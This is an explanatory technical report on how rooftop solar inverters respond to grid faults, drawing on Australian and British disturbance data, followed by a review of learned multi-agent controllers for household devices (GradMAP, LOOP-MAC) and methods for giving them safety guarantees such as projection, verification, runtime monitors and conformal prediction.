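If the two impedances are equal, the voltage falls to 0.5 per unit. If Z_f is three times as large, because the fault is further away, the voltage falls only to 0.75. The dip reaches homes through the local wires. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) simulates a fault in south-west Victoria that lowers the voltage around central Melbourne to less than 0.5 per unit. Circuit breakers typically disconnect the faulty line after 80 to 220 milliseconds, and the voltage recovers.

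Disconnecting the line also shifts the phase angle, which is the timing of the voltage wave. If two identical lines carry power with an angle of 10 degrees between their ends, losing one doubles the reactance, so the angle must grow to about 20 degrees for the remaining line to carry the same power. The voltage wave at homes on the receiving end is therefore delayed, and part of that delay occurs in a sudden jump.

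Frequency changes if the fault also removes a power station. The remaining generators slow down at an initial rate of

**df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2E),**

where f₀ is 50 Hz, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. With 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, a loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.125 Hz per second.

A phase jump can register as a change in frequency, because an inverter calculates frequency from how fast the phase advances. If the wave slips back by 15 degrees and the inverter measures over two cycles (40 milliseconds), it calculates a drop of (15/360)/0.04, or about 1 Hz, while the grid is still at 50 Hz. In laboratory tests at UNSW, some inverters reported an under-frequency trip after a disturbance to the voltage wave alone, according to AEMO's *Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021).

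### Anti-islanding and ride-through

If a falling tree cuts a feeder off from the substation, solar systems on the feeder could keep its wires live. The live section, called an island, could electrocute a repair crew that believes the line is dead. It could also damage equipment if a breaker reconnects it while its voltage wave is out of step with the grid's. Inverters therefore have anti-islanding protection, which disconnects them when voltage or frequency leaves a set range. Some systems also detect a fast change in frequency or a sudden jump in phase angle (vector shift).

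A distant transmission fault produces the same signs as an island. The grid needs inverters to stay connected during the fault, but a crew working on an isolated feeder needs them to shut down. Waiting briefly before disconnecting helps distinguish the two, because the voltage dip from a transmission fault usually ends within about 220 milliseconds, while an island does not end by itself. But a relay that reacts to a single phase jump disconnects too early to tell them apart, and a longer delay keeps an island live for longer.

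An inverter that doesn't carry on as before can respond in two main ways:

- **Tripping:** it disconnects, waits at least 60 seconds and then returns. Australia's 2015 standard requires it to take at least six minutes to climb back to full power. Under the 2005 standard it could return to full power within seconds.
- **Momentary cessation:** it stays connected but stops producing power during the dip, then resumes shortly afterwards.

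UNSW tested 27 popular inverter models from 11 manufacturers, including two models that it tested under both the 2005 and 2015 standards. When the voltage fell to 50 V for a tenth of a second, 11 of the 20 inverters set to the 2015 standard rode through (three with a momentary pause), six reduced their output and three disconnected. Of the nine set to the 2005 standard, only three rode through and five disconnected. When the phase jumped by 15 degrees, all nine inverters set to the 2005 standard rode through, but six of the 20 set to the 2015 standard reduced their output or disconnected.

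### What Australian solar did in real faults

AEMO compared these tests with readings from individual homes, supplied by the monitoring company Solar Analytics. It counted a system as disconnected if its output fell by more than 95% in at least one reading within a few minutes of a disturbance. Each reading covered 5 or 60 seconds, which is too long to show most momentary cessation. The last column of the table is AEMO's estimated share multiplied by the solar output at the time.

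| Disturbance | Lowest voltage on any phase | Solar output | Share disconnected (95% interval) | Solar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 3 March 2017: switchyard faults near Adelaide | 0.10 per unit | 440 MW | 30% (10–59%) | 132 MW |
| Victoria, 18 January 2018: faults at a terminal station | 0.45 | 680 MW | 18% (8–32%) | 122 MW |
| New South Wales, 15 April 2018: bushfires near lines | 0.62 | 590 MW | 9% (8–11%) | 55 MW |
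| New South Wales, 5 June 2018: a power station trips in Queensland | No voltage disturbance recorded | 500 MW | 1.5% (0.8–2.5%) | 8 MW |

The June event removed 750 MW of generation and lowered the frequency to 49.58 Hz, but hardly any solar disconnected. In ordinary disturbances, the voltage dip matters much more than the fall in frequency.

The voltage dip is shallower farther from the fault, so fewer systems disconnect there. After an equipment explosion at a Queensland substation in November 2019, about 25% of monitored systems within 50 km disconnected, compared with 16% across the state. Older inverters stayed off for a minute and then returned to nearly their previous output almost at once, so the grid had to absorb a second sudden change.

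### Trips caused by frequency protection

Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019 shows how different kinds of protection can add to one another. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London. National Grid ESO, which then ran the system, estimated the losses as follows in its technical report on the event:

| What disconnected | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW |
| Little Barford gas power station, in three steps | 641 MW |
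| Small generators with vector-shift protection | About 150 MW |
| Small generators with rate-of-change-of-frequency protection | About 350 MW |

The vector-shift relays reacted to the phase jump from the lightning strike. The frequency then fell as the larger plants disconnected, and relays set to trip at a change of 0.125 Hz per second removed more generation, which lowered the frequency further. The grid lost almost 1,900 MW in total, but the operator held only about 1,000 MW of fast reserve. The frequency reached 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays cut off about a million customers. The small generators included engines and wind turbines as well as solar, and Ofgem's later review suggested that more of them had tripped than the operator first estimated. Britain has since paid owners to replace vector-shift protection and to raise the rate-of-change setting to 1 Hz per second.

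Germany found a similar danger before it caused a blackout. Its connection rules had required solar inverters to switch off as soon as the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This did no harm when there was little solar, but by 2011 the rule applied to well over 10 GW. A modest surplus of power could have pushed the frequency past 50.2 Hz and switched off enough solar at once to cause a shortage several times larger than the 3 GW of fast reserve held for all of continental Europe. A 2012 ordinance required a retrofit of roughly 300,000 systems above 10 kW so that they would switch off at a range of frequencies.

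Events in Germany prompted AEMO to survey manufacturers in 2016. Australia's 2005 standard had let them choose any trip setting between 45 and 55 Hz, and their choices varied. Among older inverters with known settings, about 19% of capacity would trip by 49 Hz as the frequency fell, while just over half would stay on below 47 Hz. This spread unintentionally had the same effect as Germany's retrofit. The survey covered only about 45% of the older capacity.

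### How much power does the grid lose?

An operator holds enough reserve to cover the largest loss that it considers reasonably likely, which it calls a contingency. With rooftop solar, the calculation becomes

**shortage = power station loss + solar loss − load that disconnects.**

The last term is there because some motors, computers and other appliances also switch off when the voltage dips. Recordings from feeders in south-east Queensland suggest that a dip to 0.5 per unit removes around 8% of the load on one residential feeder. On a commercial feeder, it removes around 40% at first and 25% after five seconds. Where there was a lot of solar, the solar loss was usually larger than the load loss.

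The faults near Adelaide in March 2017 also disconnected 610 MW of power stations. The table combines that loss with AEMO's 30% estimate for solar. It assumes that 80 MW of load disconnects in every case, and the noon row assumes a larger solar fleet.

| Time of fault | Solar output | Power stations | Solar loss | Load loss | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0 MW | 610 MW | 0 MW | 80 MW | 530 MW |
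| Afternoon, as in March 2017 | 440 MW | 610 MW | 132 MW | 80 MW | 662 MW |
| Sunny noon, more solar | 1,200 MW | 610 MW | 360 MW | 80 MW | 890 MW |

An operator that sized its reserve for the night would be 360 MW short at noon. The same shortage also makes the frequency fall faster at noon, because solar displaces power stations whose spinning machines store energy. The operator can hold more reserve at noon, or reduce the output of the largest power station or the flow on a critical line, so that less power is lost if either fails.

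The load term could soon be much larger. Without a ride-through requirement, a data centre may switch to its own backup supply if the voltage stays below 0.7 per unit for more than 20 milliseconds. AEMO calculates that by 2030 one fault near western Sydney could disconnect about 1,500 MW of data centres if new ones don't have to meet the proposed standard. The grid would then have too much power instead of too little, except perhaps when enough solar or other generation tripped at the same time. Losing load also tends to raise the voltage, and an uncontrolled rise in voltage preceded the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

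### How a model represents millions of inverters

Nobody can simulate every inverter in a country separately. Operators group the solar in each area and give the group a curve that shows what fraction trips at each voltage. If area k produces Sₖ and its voltage falls to Vₖ, the total loss is

**Σ Sₖ · f(Vₖ).**

Suppose rooftop solar produces 200, 500 and 300 MW in three areas, and a fault lowers their voltages to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 per unit. If 40%, 15% and 2% of the output disconnects at those voltages (assumed values), the total loss is 80 + 75 + 6 = 161 MW. With the same inverters, a fault that lowered the voltage most in the 500 MW area would cause a larger loss. More detailed models add curves for frequency and phase jumps, and delays before inverters trip and reconnect.

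The fractions come from samples of homes. AEMO had data on between 224 and 4,179 systems for each voltage disturbance, but the samples contained too many inverters from some manufacturers and too few from others. AEMO therefore calculated a separate disconnection rate for each manufacturer with more than 30 inverters in the sample, pooled the rest, and weighted each rate by the capacity installed in the region. It also weighted the results for older and newer standards by how common each was. For March 2017, weighting lowered the estimated share of systems that disconnected from 41% to 30%, and the calculated loss by almost 50 MW.

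This weighting can't correct for differences within a manufacturer's products. Households that pay for monitoring may also have had better installers, or may have bought monitoring because their systems kept failing.

AEMO reports that its models reproduced the share of solar lost in six past voltage disturbances to within about +4/−2%. This good agreement doesn't bound the error in the next event. The check was not fully independent, because AEMO had calibrated the models using estimates from past disturbances. Those estimates are also uncertain: the 95% interval for March 2017 runs from 10% to 59%, so a model could closely match the central estimate of 30% even if both were wrong.

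There is even less evidence about how inverters respond to large changes in frequency. AEMO assumes that inverters under the 2015 standard trip half as often as the older ones in its survey. On that assumption, 8% should have disconnected in the low-frequency event of August 2018, but 4–6% did. In a high-frequency event in South Australia in January 2020, 6% should have disconnected, but 7–9% did.

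During the January 2020 event, the frequency reached 51.11 Hz, and the standard required inverters to reduce their output gradually. About 35% of the monitored systems didn't respond, and 12% disconnected completely. These two failures largely cancelled out, so the average response was close to the required one. If a software update had fixed only the disconnections, the average response would have been further from the requirement.

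Instead of relying on one estimate, a proof could allow any trip fraction in a range. With 1,200 MW of solar and the range for March 2017, it would have to cover a solar loss from 120 to about 710 MW. Both ends of the range matter because tripping worsens a shortage but relieves a surplus. Errors also don't average out across a million inverters when many share the same software. In five high-frequency events, one manufacturer's inverters disconnected at rates of 21% to 87%, while the other manufacturers compared had rates of 12% or less. The manufacturer attributed the problem to how its inverters measured the signal and decided to update much of its fleet.

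### Do newer inverters stay connected?

Australia's 2020 inverter standard, which became mandatory for new inverters in December 2021, added tests for voltage dips, phase jumps and fast changes in frequency. AEMO judged that retrofitting old inverters to ride through voltage dips would probably cost too much and could create new risks, so they will stay in use until their owners replace them.

An inverter that passes the laboratory test also needs the right settings once it is installed. Inspectors from the Clean Energy Regulator checked nearly 1,500 systems installed in 2019, under the previous standard, and could see the settings on 56% of them. Of those, 32% had wrong grid-protection settings and 37% had wrong settings for functions such as volt-var control. The network company may have approved some of the settings counted as wrong.

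In early 2023, fewer than half of new systems had the correct settings under the 2020 standard, but 80–90% did by early 2024. Manufacturers achieved much of this improvement by removing old standards from the menu that installers use, so that nobody could select one by mistake. AEMO still gave 80–90% in July 2026, but that figure comes from systems installed in the first half of 2024, before the 500,000 home batteries installed under the federal subsidy. A solar trip curve can't simply include these batteries, because a battery that trips removes supply if it was discharging and load if it was charging.

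Correct settings seem to help on small systems. After a major fault in Victoria on 13 February 2024, AEMO found that systems below 30 kW installed since April 2023 had disconnected less often than earlier ones. It found no improvement for systems of 30 to 100 kW.

Ibrahim, Mendonca Severiano and colleagues (2026) examined the same event in *High tripping rates in solar PV systems >30 kVA*, using data from another monitoring company. Six transmission towers had collapsed, and the voltage in Victoria fell as low as 0.63 per unit. Of 105 systems above 30 kVA, 41 tripped (39%), compared with 1 of 60 smaller ones (under 2%). They conclude that being above 30 kVA multiplies a system's odds of tripping by about 38 to 40.

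The rate for large systems agrees with AEMO's figure of 40%. The rate for small systems is probably too low, because AEMO's one-minute data show that 8–16% of them disconnected. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for zero output in five-minute readings, and they acknowledge that this could miss an inverter that tripped and returned within one interval. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the true rate were 8%, a sample of 60 would contain one trip or none only about 4% of the time. With AEMO's rates, the odds ratio falls to between about 4 and 8.

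The study may also exaggerate the effect of size, because it counts a whole site as tripped if any monitored inverter there trips, and large sites tend to have more inverters. Even so, AEMO has found higher trip rates for large systems in many events, so the difference is real.

Correcting the trip rate for small systems changes the estimate of how much solar power a region loses. Suppose small systems produce 80% of the region's solar power and large ones produce 20%. If the trip rate is 2% for small systems and 39% for large ones, the region loses 9.4% of its solar power. If the rate for small systems is 12% instead, the region loses 17.4%, and more than half of that loss comes from small systems.

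Nobody has established why large systems trip more. One possible cause is the separate protection relay that Australian rules required above 30 kVA until a 2024 revision raised the threshold to 200 kVA. The relay can disconnect a site whose inverters would have stayed connected. Ibrahim and colleagues found some over-voltage settings more often at sites that tripped, but had too few records to show that the settings were the cause. Among large systems, 54% of those installed under the 2020 standard tripped, compared with 24% of those under the 2015 standard. They treat this difference as inconclusive, although their test of the standard's effect gave a p-value of 0.016, below their threshold of 0.05. They also inferred each system's standard from its installation date, so some systems may have had other settings.

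In its 2026 review, AEMO reports that up to half of the solar fleet in the 200 kW to 5 MW range still doesn't comply with the standard, particularly on ride-through. It also reports that even when inverters stay connected, household load recovers from a dip faster than solar that has paused, so demand on the grid briefly jumps and sends a surge of power along transmission lines. In AEMO's simulations, a typical future spring day in South Australia with high solar output remained stable, but more extreme cases did not. AEMO also cites growing laboratory and field evidence that rooftop inverters contribute to slow oscillations on weak parts of the distribution network, and that active volt-var control can make these oscillations worse.

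## Can learned controllers for household devices come with guarantees?

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, that gets its rules from training on simulated or recorded days instead of from an engineer. Researchers have trained a thousand of them to run household devices on one simulated feeder, and the voltages stayed close to the permitted range but sometimes went outside it. Such training can't prove that the next day will be safe. A guarantee has to come from something added to the controller, such as a hard limit on each home's power. The guarantee then depends on how well the company setting the limit knows its network.

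### Why not control every device from one place?

A central computer controlling every battery, heat pump and car would need fresh readings from each device and would have to send it an instruction before conditions changed. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks*, Keren, Essayeh and colleagues (2024) call this highly inefficient because of the metering and data traffic required, even if one company could control everything. The calculation is also large. A battery that discharges at 5 pm has less energy to sell at 6 pm, so the computer can't treat each hour separately. For a million devices over a day of 96 quarter-hours, it would have to make 96 million linked decisions, even before accounting for the network's voltages.

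Multi-agent reinforcement learning moves most of this work into training. Each device has its own program, called an agent, which tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its rules to earn a higher reward, such as a lower bill. After training, the agent can act on readings from its own home. Training many agents is harder than training one, because they all change their behaviour at the same time and because a voltage violation doesn't show which of a thousand homes should have acted differently. Keren and colleagues also warn that the agents' joint behaviour can be hard to predict from each agent in isolation, so a test of one home's controller is weak evidence of how a street of homes will behave.

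### What SAGEflex set out to do

SAGEflex was ARIA's project on this problem. Its premise was that network operators and aggregators had not adopted multi-agent learning because it lacked safety guarantees. Thomas Morstyn, who works on power systems, led the project with Jakob Foerster, who works on reinforcement learning. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page lists its dates as 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. It was part of a first phase of applications for which ARIA set aside £5.4 million for around ten teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

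It aimed to produce a graded set of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to work with ARIA's planned gatekeeper. A gatekeeper checks a controller's proposed actions against a model and a safety specification, and allows only those that pass.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists two key outputs, neither of which is a gatekeeper. GradMAP is a training method for household devices, and the other output is a way for data centres to support the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power. ARIA had meanwhile cancelled the part of the programme that was to build the general-purpose workflow, according to Ammann, so the platform had less to connect to. The most useful piece for a future gatekeeper is probably GradMAP's simulator, which solves the three-phase power flow and could serve as part of a world model.

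### How GradMAP trains a thousand controllers

Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, give every home its own small neural network, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The homes share no parameters and exchange no messages in use. Training works as follows:

1. **Observe.** Each network receives eight numbers: the time, the state of its device, the home's other net demand, the import and export prices, the outdoor temperature, the local voltage, and how urgently the device must reach its target for the end of the day.
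2. **Act.** The network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to the device's power range.
3. **Simulate.** The software adds up each home's load and solves the unbalanced three-phase power flow for every quarter-hour of the day.
4. **Penalise.** The training loss is the operating cost plus λ times the voltage violation, with similar terms for device targets. If violations persist, λ rises.
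5. **Differentiate.** The software calculates how the loss would change if each home drew slightly more or less power.
6. **Reuse.** It updates the networks 80 times with the same derivatives, and a further penalty keeps the new actions close to those for which the derivatives were calculated.

The fifth step is the unusual one. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the network as a black box and learns from rewards alone. GradMAP uses the circuit equations to find out which homes caused a violation. The solver looks for voltages v that satisfy v = Φ(v, s), where s lists the homes' loads. Differentiating both sides at the solution gives

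**(I − ∂Φ/∂v) · dv/ds = ∂Φ/∂s,**

which is a set of linear equations, so the software doesn't have to trace back through every iteration of the solver. In the street with ten homes on one phase, the equation is V = 245 + 0.05P/V, where P is the total export. At 50 kW, ∂Φ/∂P is 0.196 V per kilowatt and ∂Φ/∂V is −0.0385. Each extra kilowatt therefore raises the voltage by 0.196/1.0385, or 0.19 V, and training pushes each home's export down accordingly.

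### The test on 1,000 homes

The main test used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard medium-voltage test network, with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 controllable generators. Zhou and colleagues trained the neural networks on a year of British household demand and prices and tested them on the following January. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card. A version that calculated fresh derivatives for every update reached similar results but took three to five times as long. A standard black-box method, IPPO, failed to learn at this scale, and another, MAPPO, needed too much computation to run.

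Over the 31 test days, GradMAP cost about 12% less than a simple baseline and had among the lowest violations. The baseline isn't demanding, since it leaves the batteries idle and runs every generator at full power. Results for one test day show the effect of the voltage penalty, with a voltage limit of 1.05 per unit.

| Training | Highest voltage, first phase | Second phase | Third phase | Cost of the day |
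|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 1.081 | 1.049 | 1.086 | $4,452 |
| Prices and voltage penalty | 1.058 | 1.055 | 1.060 | $4,724 |

The penalty cut the worst excess by about three-quarters and raised the cost by 6%. But all three phases still exceeded the limit, including the second, which had been within it when the networks trained on prices alone. The penalty counts only the worst voltage on the feeder at each moment, so training can lower that voltage while another rises.

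These low violations in a simulation do not prove safety. Even if 31 independent days passed without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one the next day would still be about 9%. The method also assumes that the user has a correct network model. The test ignored current limits and connected homes directly to a medium-voltage feeder, which left out the street cables where many voltage problems occur.

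### Penalties and averages

The weakness is GradMAP's reliance on a penalty, which it shares with much of the research with "safe" in its title. For example, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, train community batteries with separate penalties for voltage and line loading. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty lets violations persist if its weight is too small and makes the controller overcautious if its weight is too large. Weights that adjust during training, like λ, avoid the need to choose a fixed weight, but *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) notes that such methods guarantee safety only asymptotically, once training has converged.

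*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) proves a bound for a method tested with up to 1,000 agents. Neighbouring agents agree on a shared price for capacity, and the proof limits how far their total can exceed a cap, but the cap applies only to the long-run average. The ten-home street can carry 40.5 kW. Its homes would meet that average if they exported a combined 81 kW half the time and nothing otherwise, but the voltage would repeatedly reach 260 V. The proof also assumes that no agent's actions change another's state, which is false if the state includes the local voltage. The paper lists four earlier methods that aim for safety at every step, none of which was tested with more than 20 agents.

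### LOOP-MAC: device limits without a network

Li, Ruda and Mohammadi (2023), in *LOOP-MAC*, make a narrower promise and prove it. A virtual power plant has promised the market a certain total power, and 100 agents, each with a group of devices, must deliver it together. A neural network proposes a change y from a schedule z₀ that lies strictly inside the agent's limits. A final layer then computes

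**z = z₀ + y / max(1, ψ(y)),**

where ψ is the largest ratio, over all the limits, between the proposed change and the room available. Suppose a battery is idle and has 0.25 kWh left, enough to discharge at 3 kW for five minutes. If the network proposes 8 kW, ψ is 8/3 and the layer reduces the output to exactly 3 kW. Whatever the network proposes, the result is within the limits, so this part of the guarantee doesn't depend on training.

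After five rounds of messages, the agents' total still missed the commitment by an average of 5.1% of their combined power. Each agent then estimates the remaining gap from messages it already has and shifts its schedule to help close it, which reduced the average to 0.75%. On a separate set of test cases with 3% noise in the devices' starting states, the gap was 1.13%, and this last adjustment widened the gap in about one case in ten. ADMM, a standard optimisation method without learning, was still 79% off after five rounds.

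LOOP-MAC's proof needs convex device models, which rules out a heat pump that must be either off or above 2 kW, because it can't run at levels in between, such as 1 kW. LOOP-MAC also has no network model, so a schedule that respects every device's limits can still overload a cable.

### Three ways to add assurance

**Projection** replaces a proposed action with the nearest one in a set already proved safe. If ten homes propose to export 5 kW each and the street can carry 40.5 kW, the nearest safe point gives each home 4.05 kW. If nine propose 4 kW and the tenth proposes 10 kW, projection cuts every home's export by 0.55 kW, including the nine that proposed only 4 kW. Finding the nearest point also requires knowing all ten proposals at once. If each home has a separate limit, each device can do the projection alone by clipping its export to that limit.

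A verifier can check a neural network's output for every input in a range. For networks made of ReLUs, neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative, an exact method treats each neuron as on or off and searches for the worst case. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that the exact method scales poorly. If GradMAP used ReLUs, the networks for the 1,000 homes would have 16,000 on-off neurons in total at a single time step.

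The alternative is to calculate bounds layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its value lies between −1 and 2, and the next layer starts from that range. This is fast but can give bounds that are too wide, because the neurons may never all reach their extremes for the same input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a tool of this kind and ways to train controllers that are easier to verify. One way is to search for inputs that break the required property, add them to the training data and repeat.

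Verifying one home's neural network is feasible because it has only eight inputs. A useful property to verify might be that the battery never discharges when the local voltage is above 253 V. Verifying a property of the whole feeder would require analysing all the homes' neural networks and the power-flow equations together.

**Monitoring with a simple fallback.** A monitor lets the learned controller act until the next step could become unsafe, then hands over to a simpler controller with a safety proof. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, build the monitor from a function h of the system's state x that is negative in every unsafe state. While the simple controller is in charge, h must satisfy

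**∇h(x) · f(x, u) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0,**

where f gives the rate of change of the state under control action u, and σ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. As h approaches zero, it can't fall any further, so the system never crosses into the unsafe region. At each step the monitor predicts h for the learned controller's proposed action, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches if the result is not positive or if the state could leave the range for which that error bound holds. Damare and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe for good if it starts in a state from which the simple controller can recover. In simulations, it held even when they attacked the neural controller.

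A weaker kind of monitor simulates one step ahead and cancels any action that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) does this for line loading and falls back to taking no action. On a feeder, taking no action could be the wrong choice. If the sun comes out over a street already near 253 V, the voltage exceeds the limit unless the controller acts.

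| Method | Guarantee | Model needed | Largest relevant test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Every action lies in the safe set | A correct safe set | 100 agents, device limits only (Li and colleagues) | Lost capacity; shared data unless each home has its own limit |
| Verification | A property holds for every input in a range | The neural network, plus the feeder for any claim about voltage | Apparently none for many household controllers on one feeder | Computing time, or bounds too wide to be useful |
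| Monitor and fallback | The state stays safe from any recoverable start | Equations for how the system changes over time, and its present state | A microgrid with up to three generators or batteries (Damare and colleagues) | Time spent under the simpler controller; finding h |

### Guarantees from past data

Conformal prediction needs no model of the network. Suppose software predicts the highest voltage in a street each day, and the company has recorded the prediction error on 199 past days. It sorts the errors and takes the 190th smallest, say 1.8 V. The probability that the next day's error will be no larger than this is at least 190/200, or 95%. A controller that keeps the predicted voltage below 251.2 V should therefore keep the actual voltage below 253 V on at least 95% of days. This works for any prediction method, but a poor one needs a larger margin.

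Like an aggregator's promise based on past events, this guarantee fails if conditions change. It requires the days to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them was equally likely. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) lists this as its only assumption about the data. A new controller can violate this assumption by changing the voltages, so errors recorded before it was switched on may not represent the errors on later days.

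The 95% is also an average over all days. A controller could reach it by never failing on three-quarters of days and failing on 20% of the rest, perhaps the hottest ones. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) describes this as marginal rather than conditional coverage.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions a simple remedy for a sequence of steps, which is to divide the permitted risk among them. Dividing the sample specification's 0.1% among 288 steps would take about 288,000 past readings for each step, or 789 years of data at one reading per day. Using only each day's worst error reduces this to 999 days.

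Versions of conformal prediction for changing data exist, but their guarantees are weaker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) uses one to put ranges around forecasts of solar output and load, so its stated probability applies to the forecasts, not the voltages. In *Hierarchical Probabilistic Conformal Prediction for Distributed Energy Resources Adoption* (2024), the bound that doesn't assume exchangeability contains an error term that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of observations. If its constant is 1, the term is still about 0.29 with 1,000 observations, which is too large to support a claim of 95% coverage.

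### Dividing the proof with contracts

The split that household limits make between the home's proof and the network company's can be written as two contracts, each with a promise that holds as long as certain assumptions do:

- **The home:** if it holds a valid limit, its net import and export stay within that limit.
- **The network company:** if every home stays within its limit, the transformer voltage stays in the forecast range and the wiring matches the records, then every voltage and current stays within its own limit.

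If both contracts hold, along with the company's assumptions about the transformer and the wiring, the street is safe whatever the learned controllers do. A neural network trained with GradMAP could choose the battery's power, and a few lines of ordinary code could clip it to the limits, so nobody would have to verify the neural network. The aggregator doesn't need a model of the electricity network either. In the battery study by Fang and colleagues, the limits enter the schedule as fixed numbers.

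The home's contract needs more than fixed import and export limits, because a home can't always stay within them. Suppose a home with a 4 kW export limit discharges its battery at 6 kW while a 2 kW kettle is on. When the kettle switches off, the home exports 6 kW until the battery reacts, so the contract has to state how long that may last. An import limit can also be impossible to keep. If the limit is 7 kW and someone turns on a 9 kW shower, stopping the car charger isn't enough. LOOP-MAC's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a schedule strictly within the limits always exists.

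A building that promises the grid a cut in demand also needs a safety margin. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) works through a hypothetical request for an office building to cut its demand by 120 kW for two hours. The verifier checks plans against the worst value within the stated uncertainty of the building's thermal model. The building's software therefore has to replace its first plan, a 150 kW cut, with one that cools the rooms in advance and delivers 120 kW.

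### Wrong phase data

The earlier limit of 6.3 kW per home assumes that the ten homes are split four, three and three across the three phases, with the transformer at 248 V. If the phase assumed to have four homes actually has five, those five can raise its voltage to 254.2 V when the other homes stop exporting. If all ten are on one phase, the voltage reaches 260 V. In both cases every home has kept its contract, and only the network company's assumption about the wiring is wrong.

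Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how incorrect records affect a software gate that checks requests for more solar export against a model of the 123-bus feeder. The requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit. The gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the records were correct and 42% when they listed a solar installation on the wrong phase.

A stricter gate also read four independent meters and first released only a quarter or half of the requested power, so that it could compare the actual voltage change with the prediction. It approved 12%. Many of the remaining errors came from the smaller trial release, which often changed the voltage too little to distinguish from meter noise. The same checks cut unsafe approvals from 24% to 10% when a cable's impedance was wrong, and from 12% to 3% when an inverter's volt-var control was off but recorded as on. However,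 the stricter gate rejected 22% of safe requests even when all the records were right.

### A lost signal

GradMAP's networks keep working if a home loses its connection, as long as the device has stored the day's prices. LOOP-MAC keeps devices within their limits regardless of which messages arrive, although the total may drift from the commitment. Neither property helps if the missing message set a lower export limit.

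Suppose each of the ten homes on one phase has a limit of 4 kW, calculated for 245 V at the transformer. The internet link fails, and the transformer voltage then rises to 249 V. The company would now allow only 2 kW per home, but the homes can't receive the new limit. At 4 kW each, they raise the voltage to about 257 V. When the old limit expires, the inverters fall back to 1.5 kW and the voltage drops to 252 V.

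The fallback is safe here, but the network can become unsafe before every device has switched to it. The network company therefore has to prove that each limit is safe at the worst transformer voltage that could occur before the last device falls back. A longer expiry time avoids needless fallbacks during brief faults, but the company then has to set lower limits on ordinary days.
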